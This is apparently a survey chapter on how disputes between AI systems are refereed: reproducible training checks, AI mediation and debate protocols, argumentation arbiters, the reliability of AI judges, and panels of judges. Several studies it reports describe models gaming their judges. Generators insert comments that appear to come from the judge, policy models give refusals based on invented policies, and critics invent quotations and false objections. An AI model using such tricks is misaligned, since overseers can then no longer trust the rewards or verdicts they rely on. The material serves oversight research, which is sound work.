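Taking a fingerprint after every training step would be slow, since each one takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters. The providers therefore save their state only at intervals and rerun the stretch in dispute. A dispute adds less than 6% to each provider's work with 20 saved states per round and about 1% with 100, but 100 saved states take up several terabytes.

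Two honest providers can still get different results if they use different hardware. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split long sums among many small units and combine the parts in different orders. A difference in the last digit changes the whole fingerprint, so a referee that required an exact match would rule against an honest provider.

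Arun and colleagues fixed the order of the operations in software. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, this made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. On the smaller T4, the increases were 218% and 374%. With two providers, training on the A100 takes a little over three times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs, which would remove the need for a second provider, take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself. The software handled only one GPU per provider, but developers increasingly spread training over many. The method also needs providers that are unlikely to collude or fail together, as they might if they rented space in the same data center.

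In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences instead. They measured how much each operator's results vary across four types of GPU and set a tolerance for each operator. A provider runs the model with ordinary software, and the result becomes final unless someone challenges it in time. After a challenge, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operator. The challenger then chooses whether to check if the provider's output is off by more than the largest rounding error mathematically possible, or to have a committee rerun the operator and vote using the measured tolerance.

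Yao and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers by hiding small errors within these limits. No attacks succeeded against the measured tolerances, which for language models were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits. Against the mathematical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The committee is therefore the better check, but it works only if most of its members are honest. Allowing for hardware differences brings back the majority vote that refereed delegation was designed to avoid.

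The system adds 0.3% to the time Qwen3-8B takes to answer, not counting the work of challengers, who have to rerun the model. Users' fees pay for random audits, so the system doesn't rely entirely on volunteers. If audits and challenges together cover 5% of results and a provider saves $1 by using a smaller model, a penalty of just over $20 makes cheating unprofitable. So few checks are enough because the provider gains so little by cheating. In Landis's main example, a successful theft is worth 24 times the stake, so random checks would have to cover more than 96% of claims.

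### Disputes with no step to rerun

These checks show only that a provider ran the agreed program on the agreed input. If a language model gives a false answer when run correctly, two honest providers will return the same false answer, so there will be nothing to dispute.

Nehab and colleagues explain that the method also requires the parties to agree on a starting state and on an exact rule that leads from each state to the next. Most disagreements between AI systems lack both. In the contract dispute between Rogers and Aliant, both companies accepted the English words of section 8.1, but no exact rule determines what a comma means, so narrowing the dispute to the comma still leaves a question of interpretation. The companies also disagreed about whether the regulator could consider the French text, so they did not share a starting state.

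Disputes about evidence and quality are also hard to narrow to one step that anyone can check. Two systems can agree on what each of ten studies found and still disagree about whether a drug works, because they give the studies different weight. A research report can be poor even if no sentence in it is wrong. Some blockchain systems send questions like these to juries of token holders or AI models.

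The parties could agree to treat an AI judge as the program, with its software, instructions and order of arithmetic all fixed. If they then disagreed about what the judge had decided, they could narrow the dispute to a single multiplication and settle it by checking that step. This would not show that the decision was right, because a judge that misread the contract would misread it the same way on every run.

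## Can the third party mediate or calculate instead of judging?

A third party can avoid ruling on the merits by helping the two sides agree, or by applying a fixed formula to the arguments they submit. Either way, it doesn't have to understand a dispute that may be too hard for it. Mediation makes the outcome depend on which side gives way, and a formula makes it depend on who decides that one argument defeats another.

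### Letting the two sides settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted human mediation to AI systems. In their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, two models called consultants look for the right answer together instead of each defending its own:

1. Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question independently and lists its reasoning. The protocol continues only if they disagree.
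2. Each reads the other's reasoning and lists every point of conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. It says which side has the stronger argument on each point. This is how the consultants look for the crux.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
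5. A weaker model, the judge, gives the final answer. It may override an agreement it distrusts.

No separate mediator takes part. The written instructions do the mediator's work, and the judge comes in only at the end.

In one example, the consultants had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and pick the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o chose 6, although its working was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, from (3 + 3/7) × 7. After reading each other's reasoning, they swapped answers, and on the next turn they swapped back. On the third turn, Claude noticed the missing 7 and kept 3/7, GPT-4o switched to 3/7, and the judge accepted their answer. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, the discussion would have ended with both consultants choosing 6.

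### Is it better than debate?

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. Of these, 227 came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 225 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines. The other 168 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with questions on more than 100 subjects. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

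The researchers compared the protocol with a five-round debate and with independent advice, in which each consultant made its case to the judge without seeing the other's. The table shows average accuracy for each pair of consultants.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
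| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better at picking the right consultant than tossing a coin between the two answers, which would have scored 50%. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and test, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But with GPT-4o and Claude, independent advice did better than either method.

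The better consultant alone also beat Disagreement Resolution overall. Claude and Kimi were each the better consultant in their respective pairs on all three tests. Anyone who knew the models' records could have taken the better one's answer without the discussion or the judge.

Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each consultant was right about half the time, to separate the effect of the discussion from the strength of one consultant. Always following the same consultant would then score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations, against 42% for debate, so the discussion helped overall. But with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was only about 35%. On those questions, the discussion changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

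The advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone on each test. Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judge, but debate was 3.7 and 2.8 points ahead with the other two. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Since the better method changed within this narrow range of judges, the results may not hold for current models.

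### The agreement trap

The judge had very little influence on these results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the consultants agreed in 607 of 619 completed runs. The judge adopted their answer in 363 of 365 cases with the first pair and in all 242 with the second, although its instructions allowed it to disagree. The reported accuracies imply that more than 200 of these agreed answers were wrong. Always accepting the consultants' agreed answer would have given almost the same results, so the consultants were effectively deciding in place of the judge.

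Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. It happens when the consultant with the right answer gives it up. Neither side then argues for the right answer or has a reason to appeal, whereas in a debate the judge would still hear the case for that answer.

The consultants' stated confidence did little to warn the judge of wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues counted high confidence as 75% and medium as 50%, then squared the gap between that percentage and the outcome. A wrong answer therefore scores 0.56 at high confidence and 0.25 at medium confidence. When models moved to a wrong answer or kept one, their average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55. They must therefore have reported high confidence in most of these cases, as they did when they were right.

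Agreement also favors whichever side is less willing to change its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, towards the truth in 50% and away from it in 36%. Claude changed its answer in 46% of its turns, so the pair's success depended mainly on Claude.

This would be a serious weakness if one consultant were dishonest, because it could refuse to change its answer and wait for an accommodating partner to give in. The protocol assumes that both consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that dishonest models would harm debate in a similar way, but debate theorists at least try to give an honest side a way to defeat a dishonest one. Jiang and colleagues tested consultants instructed to be more agreeable, and others whose most persuasive message was selected each turn. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%, but neither test included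 a consultant told to defend an answer it knew was false.

The paper also gives a proof that the protocol beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. The proof assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an agreement. Under the proof, the chance that both consultants end up right is at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome for the less accurate consultant. On the scale used in the experiment, β is at least (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, so the proof guarantees at most a 50% chance. The case for the protocol therefore depends on the experiments.

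### Calculating which arguments survive

An arbiter can also work like a calculator. Dung (1995) developed a theory of argument in which the only information needed is which arguments attack which others. The parties supply the arguments and attacks, and the arbiter applies a fixed rule. The most cautious common rule produces a set called the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
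2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, then return to step 2. Stop when nothing changes.

The contract dispute between Rogers and Aliant gives an example with three arguments:

- **C:** The comma allows either side to leave at any time on a year's notice.
- **F:** The French version allows notice only a year before the contract expires. F attacks C.
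- **O:** The regulator cannot consider outside evidence about an unambiguous clause. O attacks F.

Nothing attacks O, so the arbiter accepts it and rejects F. Only F attacked C, so the arbiter accepts C as well. Aliant wins, although nobody has shown that Rogers was wrong about what the French text means.

In symbols, let Γ(S) be the set of arguments whose attackers are all attacked by members of S. The calculation starts from the empty set:

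Γ(∅) = {O}, Γ({O}) = {O, C}, Γ({O, C}) = {O, C}.

Suppose Rogers adds a fourth argument, E, that the two language versions are equally authoritative, so the French text is not outside evidence. If E attacks O, the arbiter accepts E and rejects O. It then accepts F and rejects C, so Rogers wins. Dung summarised the principle with an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best."

The calculation doesn't check whether E is a good answer to O. The real regulator had to decide that itself before it could treat the two versions as equal.

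If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded rule accepts neither. A more permissive rule, preferred semantics, selects the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict internally and can counter every attack from outside. Here there are two such sets, one for each side, and somebody has to choose between them.

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried both rules on AI agents negotiating the requirements for new software. In a self-driving car project, one agent wanted fast processing and another wanted a limit on power use. The grounded rule excluded both demands and left the conflict for a person to review. Preferred semantics, combined with a priority order that put speed above energy saving, kept the fast processing. Across five projects with conflicts of this kind, the grounded rule accepted an average of 9.6 arguments and preferred semantics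 accepted 13.4, so whoever chooses the rule partly decides the outcome.

### Who decides what counts as an attack?

The arbiter in *Rashomon Memory* uses the grounded rule. In the paper's demonstration, three AI agents interpret a company's dealings with a client, including a 15% discount, from the viewpoints of customer relations, risk and finance. One agent attacks another's interpretation by claiming that it would mislead the person asking the question.

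When the user asked about the company's current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked the finance and relations agents, and the finance agent attacked the relations agent. Only the risk agent's interpretation survived. When the user asked how to prepare for a quarterly review, all three agents attacked one another. No interpretation survived, so the system presented all three and reported that they conflicted. The arbiter handled both questions without assessing the discount or the client.

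A single attack can change such a result. If the risk agent had not attacked the finance agent over the first question, both interpretations would have survived. If the relations agent had attacked the risk agent, even with a poor argument, every interpretation would have been attacked and the arbiter would have reported a deadlock.

The language models that make the attacks therefore largely determine the outcome. Their instructions are to attack only for a genuine reason related to the question, and they did not attack indiscriminately in four test questions. *Rashomon Memory* identifies their reliability as the main open problem and does not claim that the system outperforms simpler ones.

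Cheng and colleagues limit this freedom by defining most attacks in advance. A criticism attacks the proposal it rejects. A revision attacks both the proposal it replaces and the criticism it resolves. For example, a safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to combine and verify a car's sensor readings. An efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 milliseconds to plan its next move. The safety agent then proposes a quick check within 30 milliseconds and a thorough one within 500. This revision defeats both the original proposal and the objection. However, a language model still has to identify it as a revision that resolves the objection. If the model is wrong, the system discards a valid objection.

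Another model looks for conflicts between separate negotiations, and the system counts a conflict as an attack only if the model's confidence reaches a set threshold. At the threshold of 0.85 used in the main experiments, this step added no attacks. At 0.50, it added 18 in the self-driving car project and 9 in a bookkeeping project. Changing the threshold can therefore change which arguments survive, even if the parties say the same things.

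The record of attacks does make these decisions easier to inspect. A person can delete an attack and see the new result in under a second. Three raters gave the system's justifications an average of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. But for that version they saw only the final list of requirements, so they may simply have preferred some explanation to none. The system with formal argumentation also covered fewer of the applicable regulatory clauses (84.7% against 98.2%), although the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of it to clauses that appeared in rejected proposals and were not repeated in the revisions.

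### Does the calculation improve accuracy?

A traceable result can still be wrong. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions, such as which side won. One existing method, ArgLLM, has a language model generate arguments for and against an answer and estimate their strength, then combines the estimates with a formula. ArgLLM was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a model that answered directly.

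Their own method starts with the best model's estimate of the answer and adjusts it using arguments written from each speaker's viewpoint. It reached 78.4%, 1.4 points above that model answering directly. When the researchers replaced the starting estimate with a neutral 50%, accuracy fell to 74.8%. Most of the gain over ArgLLM remained, but the advantage over answering directly almost disappeared.

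For fact-checking, Han and colleagues used the grounded rule on passages from the web. If two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and a language model receives the result before it answers. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A news headline suggested it had, but the report below it attributed the tear to vomiting. A model gave the report a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the report attacked the headline. If the scores had been reversed, the headline would have attacked the report.

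With ten passages per question, the rule accepted every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, so it usually didn't help the model choose between them. On one test, adding both the credibility scores and the rule's results raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Adding only the rule's results lowered it to 76.7%.

### Arbiters made of fixed code

The simplest calculating arbiter needs no arguments. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which AI agents search for offers but ordinary code sets the price. The buyer's side states a private maximum and the seller's side a private minimum. If the maximum is above the catalog price, the code lowers it to that price. If the minimum is still no higher than the maximum, the code sets the price halfway between them.

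Suppose a trip is listed at $1,050, the buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept as little as $910. The arbiter sets the price at ($1,000 + $910)/2 = $955, and the buyer can then approve or decline it. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no deal. The language models on either side can't change these numbers, so neither agent can talk the other into a bad price.

The code cannot check whether the stated limits are true. If the buyer claimed a maximum of $920, the price would fall to $915. The price also reveals private information, since a buyer who stated a maximum of $1,000 can work out from a price of $955 that the seller's minimum was $910. Cognizant acknowledges both problems and adds that an arbiter everyone has to use could become a bottleneck for governance.

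Code of this kind can settle only what the parties have expressed as numbers. It leaves out quality, timing, cancellation terms and risk, and any change in the buyer's requirements needs a new deal. In the invented dispute over a hotel booked in the wrong Portland, the formula could have set a price for the room in Maine, but it could not have determined who should pay for the mistake.

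## How reliable are AI judges, and what happens when models train against them?

Elasky and colleagues summarise two 2024 papers on debate. Khan and others found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and others found smaller gains, or none, when the judge could read everything the debaters could.

A debater can help a judge who can't see the text just by quoting it, but if the judge already has all the material, the debater has to point out a mistake the judge would otherwise miss.

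### What a critic adds

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case in 2026 with newer models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then acted as critic and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model acted as judge and ruled the solution right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only from the solver. Software tests and hidden answers showed which rulings were mistaken.

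The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all solutions judged, first without a critic and then with one. The last column shows how often the critic objected to a correct solution.

| Solver and critic / judge | Judge endorsed a wrong solution | Judge rejected a right solution | Critic objected to a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 0.8% |
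| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 10.7% |

The critic clearly helped the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen judges, mostly by reducing how often they endorsed wrong solutions. Such endorsements still made up 72% to 100% of these three judges' remaining errors. Opus 4.5 endorsed about 70% of wrong solutions without a critic and about 47% with one.

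Critics missed real faults much more often than they invented objections. The Opus critic, for example, agreed with about half of the wrong solutions. Invented objections were more common on code than on puzzles, and in most of them the critic had traced the program incorrectly. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false objection is easier to expose on a puzzle, which comes with several worked examples, than on code that the judge reads but doesn't run.

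The critic didn't improve results for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. In both cases it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself when it had a critique to read. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. That fell to 31% with a critic, and in the rest of those verdicts it mostly repeated what the others had said. An AI model classified the transcripts to produce these percentages, and no person checked its labels.

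Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit. This finding comes from five pairs of models, which are too few to establish a general rule. In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of capability.

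### Do verdicts hold under pressure?

An accurate judge may still change its verdict when someone argues with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a request is unsafe or whether AI wrote a text.

The researchers first made changes that should not affect the verdict. They repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The researchers did not test rewording, because even a small change in wording can alter a rule's meaning.

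They then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. On tasks with two possible verdicts, the share that had changed was:

| Type of pushback | After one turn | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% |
| A false claim that three independent reviewers disagree | 32% | 44% |
| An AI persuader that adapts its arguments | 31% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure for scripted pushback, 25% to 71%, appears to cover only the false claim about reviewers, on tasks with two possible verdicts.

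Most of the changes moved away from the reference answer, 56% to 63% of them under scripted pushback and 70% with the AI persuader. A judge that is right 60% of the time and changes its verdicts at random would also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The scripted challenges may therefore have given the judges very little information about which verdicts were wrong.

Consistency under neutral changes did not predict resistance to argument. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, reversing only 2% of its verdicts after neutral changes, but it reversed 44% under sustained pressure. Verdicts were more likely to change on items where the nine judges had initially disagreed.

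The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the AI persuader did about as well as it had on the borderline cases. The study had no human judges for comparison. Many AI judges today give one verdict and receive no reply, so pushback can't affect them, but a protocol that lets the losing side contest a ruling exposes its judge to this pressure.

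### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

A judge can also notice a fault that nobody acts on. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. The judge could also write a note about any bug it suspected. A separate automatic gate passed or failed the conversation.

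Human reviewers read the full transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had rejected none of the conversations.

The judge often detected failures, writing bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described problems with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand tone. For example, a customer might mention a dairy allergy halfway through an order and then ask the agent to confirm the order. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. The judge marked failures in this kind of conversation as tone problems.

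The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the scores or the notes, so a more capable judge would not have changed its decisions.

A gate that misses most defects also makes a product look better than it is. If it catches one faulty conversation in five and raises no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 10% means about 50% of conversations are faulty. A reported rate of zero can't be corrected this way, and only an independent review can reveal the true rate.

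The study covers a single agent. A program generated the conversations, and their orders were more complicated than those real customers would usually place. Real traffic would probably contain more of the simple faults that the judge handled better. The count of 23 defects also relied on one analyst. When two people independently reviewed another sample of 80 conversations, they agreed on 90% of them, but each found defects that the other missed.

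### Why training multiplies a judge's errors

When an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more answers like it, whereas in ordinary use the same mistake lets through only one wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It writes six of its 60 wrong answers in a confident style that the judge always accepts. The judge grades the other 94 answers correctly, so it makes six mistakes. Training rewards the model for answers the judge accepts, so the model uses the confident style more often. Once all 60 wrong answers use it, the judge accepts all 100 answers and makes 60 mistakes, although neither the judge nor the model's knowledge has changed.

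Researchers use the term "judge hacking" to mean winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A model can do this without intending to deceive.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect of training against an AI judge, using very small models and school mathematics problems. When a model trained against a judge of its own size, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. With a judge about five times larger, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. When Wang rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The larger judge still accepted some wrong answers, including a fluent solution that was correct at every step until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of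 41.

A judge's size relative to the model it graded was a poor guide to how well it resisted being fooled. One judge was about six times larger than its model, but the model learned to fool it 3.5 times sooner than another model learned to fool a more accurate judge that was only five times larger. This suggests that a judge's accuracy matters more than its relative size, although Wang tested too few combinations of judge and model to separate the two effects statistically.

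Having a judge reason before it rules may only change what the model learns to exploit. Liu and colleagues found that judges without reasoning were easy to exploit. Reasoning judges held up better, but models learned to fool them with refusals based on invented policies.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a challenger could prevent judge hacking. The team, at Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems and the following procedure:

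1. A generator (the claimant) works on the problem in private, then shows a written solution with a final answer.
2. A critic (the challenger) reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge rules eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

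A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen during training. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

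At its peak, the generator solved 72.6% of new problems when it trained against the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain is only about two points, and the 45% is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. More important, the generator's accuracy levelled off near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer without the true answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

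### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC compares the judge's verdicts with the truth using four counts: right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those along with 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.87. If the generator then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to about 0.40, although the judge is still right 80% of the time. Accuracy understates the damage because most of the answers are right and the judge still accepts them.

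Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and late in training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the generator did not develop the same tricks.

Some of this difference may come from the training settings, since slower learning could by itself delay judge hacking. For debate, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train the generator.

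### Weaker judges and longer debates

When the team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the generator hacked it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. The versions with and without the reply both trained a critic as well as a generator, so slower learning is less likely to explain why the reply helped.

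With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues found for single verdicts. Extra turns seem worthwhile mainly when the judge can't work through the problem alone.

The debates got worse even where the results improved. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. Critics instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like those told to attack, because they received a reward only when the generator lost.

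The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the rewards in training taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Why critics needed a word limit

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes early runs in which the critic's arguments had no length limit. The judge tended to favor longer arguments, and the critic's grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

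Some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit of this kind can keep the critic from explaining them fully. The limit also doesn't stop the critic from trying to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that critics still used capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws in place of arguments.

Some researchers don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, because developers keep only the generator's first answer once training is over, and the critic has done its job if that answer improves. They compare the critic to a defense lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt. This works for training, but in a real dispute people rely on the verdict itself, and a critic that wins with false objections makes the judge reject true claims.

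In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers, but this did not solve the problem. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers think the judge's decisions may have been too inconsistent for the critics to learn from, or too hard to change.

### When critics exploit the judge

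Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and saw judge hacking get worse. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of their debate, the critic spoke last. It learned to attack every solution in harsh language, including some it had agreed with in its first critique, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

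The generator's accuracy still rose. Training depends on which answers receive more reward than others, so a harsh judge can still improve the generator. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, right answers receive five times as much reward on average. But if this judge settled disputes, it would reject nine out of ten true claims.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so they think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words) to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind model had harder problems and more to learn, so giving correct answers may have been an easier way to win.

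The word limit seems at least as important. DeepMind's critics also took over the debate when they had no word limit, and a limit of 768 tokens allows several times as many words as DeepMind's 50 to 150. Speaking last can't fully explain the result, because the critic also had the last word in DeepMind's main experiment. Nor can the weak judge, since Wells and colleagues saw the same trend, though it developed more slowly, when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

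The two teams used different models, problems and training methods, and Wells and colleagues reported results from a single random seed. Nobody has yet varied the word limit and task difficulty separately to see which one matters. The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both teams saw the generator improve and saw critics exploit the judge when they had enough room.

### Questions without an answer key

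Both teams could detect judge hacking because they used mathematics problems, where they could compare the verdicts with the true answers. With a research report or a legal argument, developers would see only the judge's scores going up. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results extend to such tasks.

There are reasons to expect worse results outside mathematics. A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems itself has some protection against bad arguments, but it can't work out a correct answer to a question of values in the same way. Quibbles are also easier to dismiss in mathematics. The DeepMind critics learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems, but this rarely won them a majority of votes. In the contract dispute between Rogers and Aliant, an argument about a comma won the first ruling, so a judge of contract disputes can't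 ignore such points.

The gap in ability between the judge and the generator was also small. The judge solved about 67% of the problems on its own, and the generator peaked at about 75%. A person or an older model overseeing a far more capable system might miss kinds of error that never came up in these experiments.

The mathematics tests may have made debate look worse than it would elsewhere, because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone. When the critic exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. In a research report, a serious flaw in the reasoning may be enough to reject the conclusion.

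For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge that is not used in training as a stand-in for the truth. But a stand-in can share the training judge's weaknesses. The one Liu and colleagues used, for example, also rewarded the invented-policy refusals.

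## Do panels and appeals correct a faulty judge?

A panel can correct one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges don't make the same mistake. AI judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them improves accuracy much less than it would if their mistakes were independent. An appeal to a larger panel of similar judges has the same weakness.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels comes from Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each judge is right with the same probability, and their mistakes are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

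With five judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Eleven such judges would be right 98.8% of the time.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a panel less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of five is right 32% of the time, and on a panel of eleven only 25%. This matters for appeals because people are likely to appeal many of the hard disputes.

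Judges who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some disputes are hard for all of them. Suppose one dispute in five is hard, and each judge gets 95% of the easy disputes right but only 20% of the hard ones. A single judge is then right 80% of the time, and a panel of eleven is right only 80.2% of the time, because it almost always gets the hard disputes wrong.

### How much is an extra vote worth?

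Error correlation measures how strongly judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. In the example above it is about 0.56. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies on a panel of n judges:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n,

where ε is each judge's chance of being wrong and r is the error correlation. For m independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is ε(1 − ε)/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

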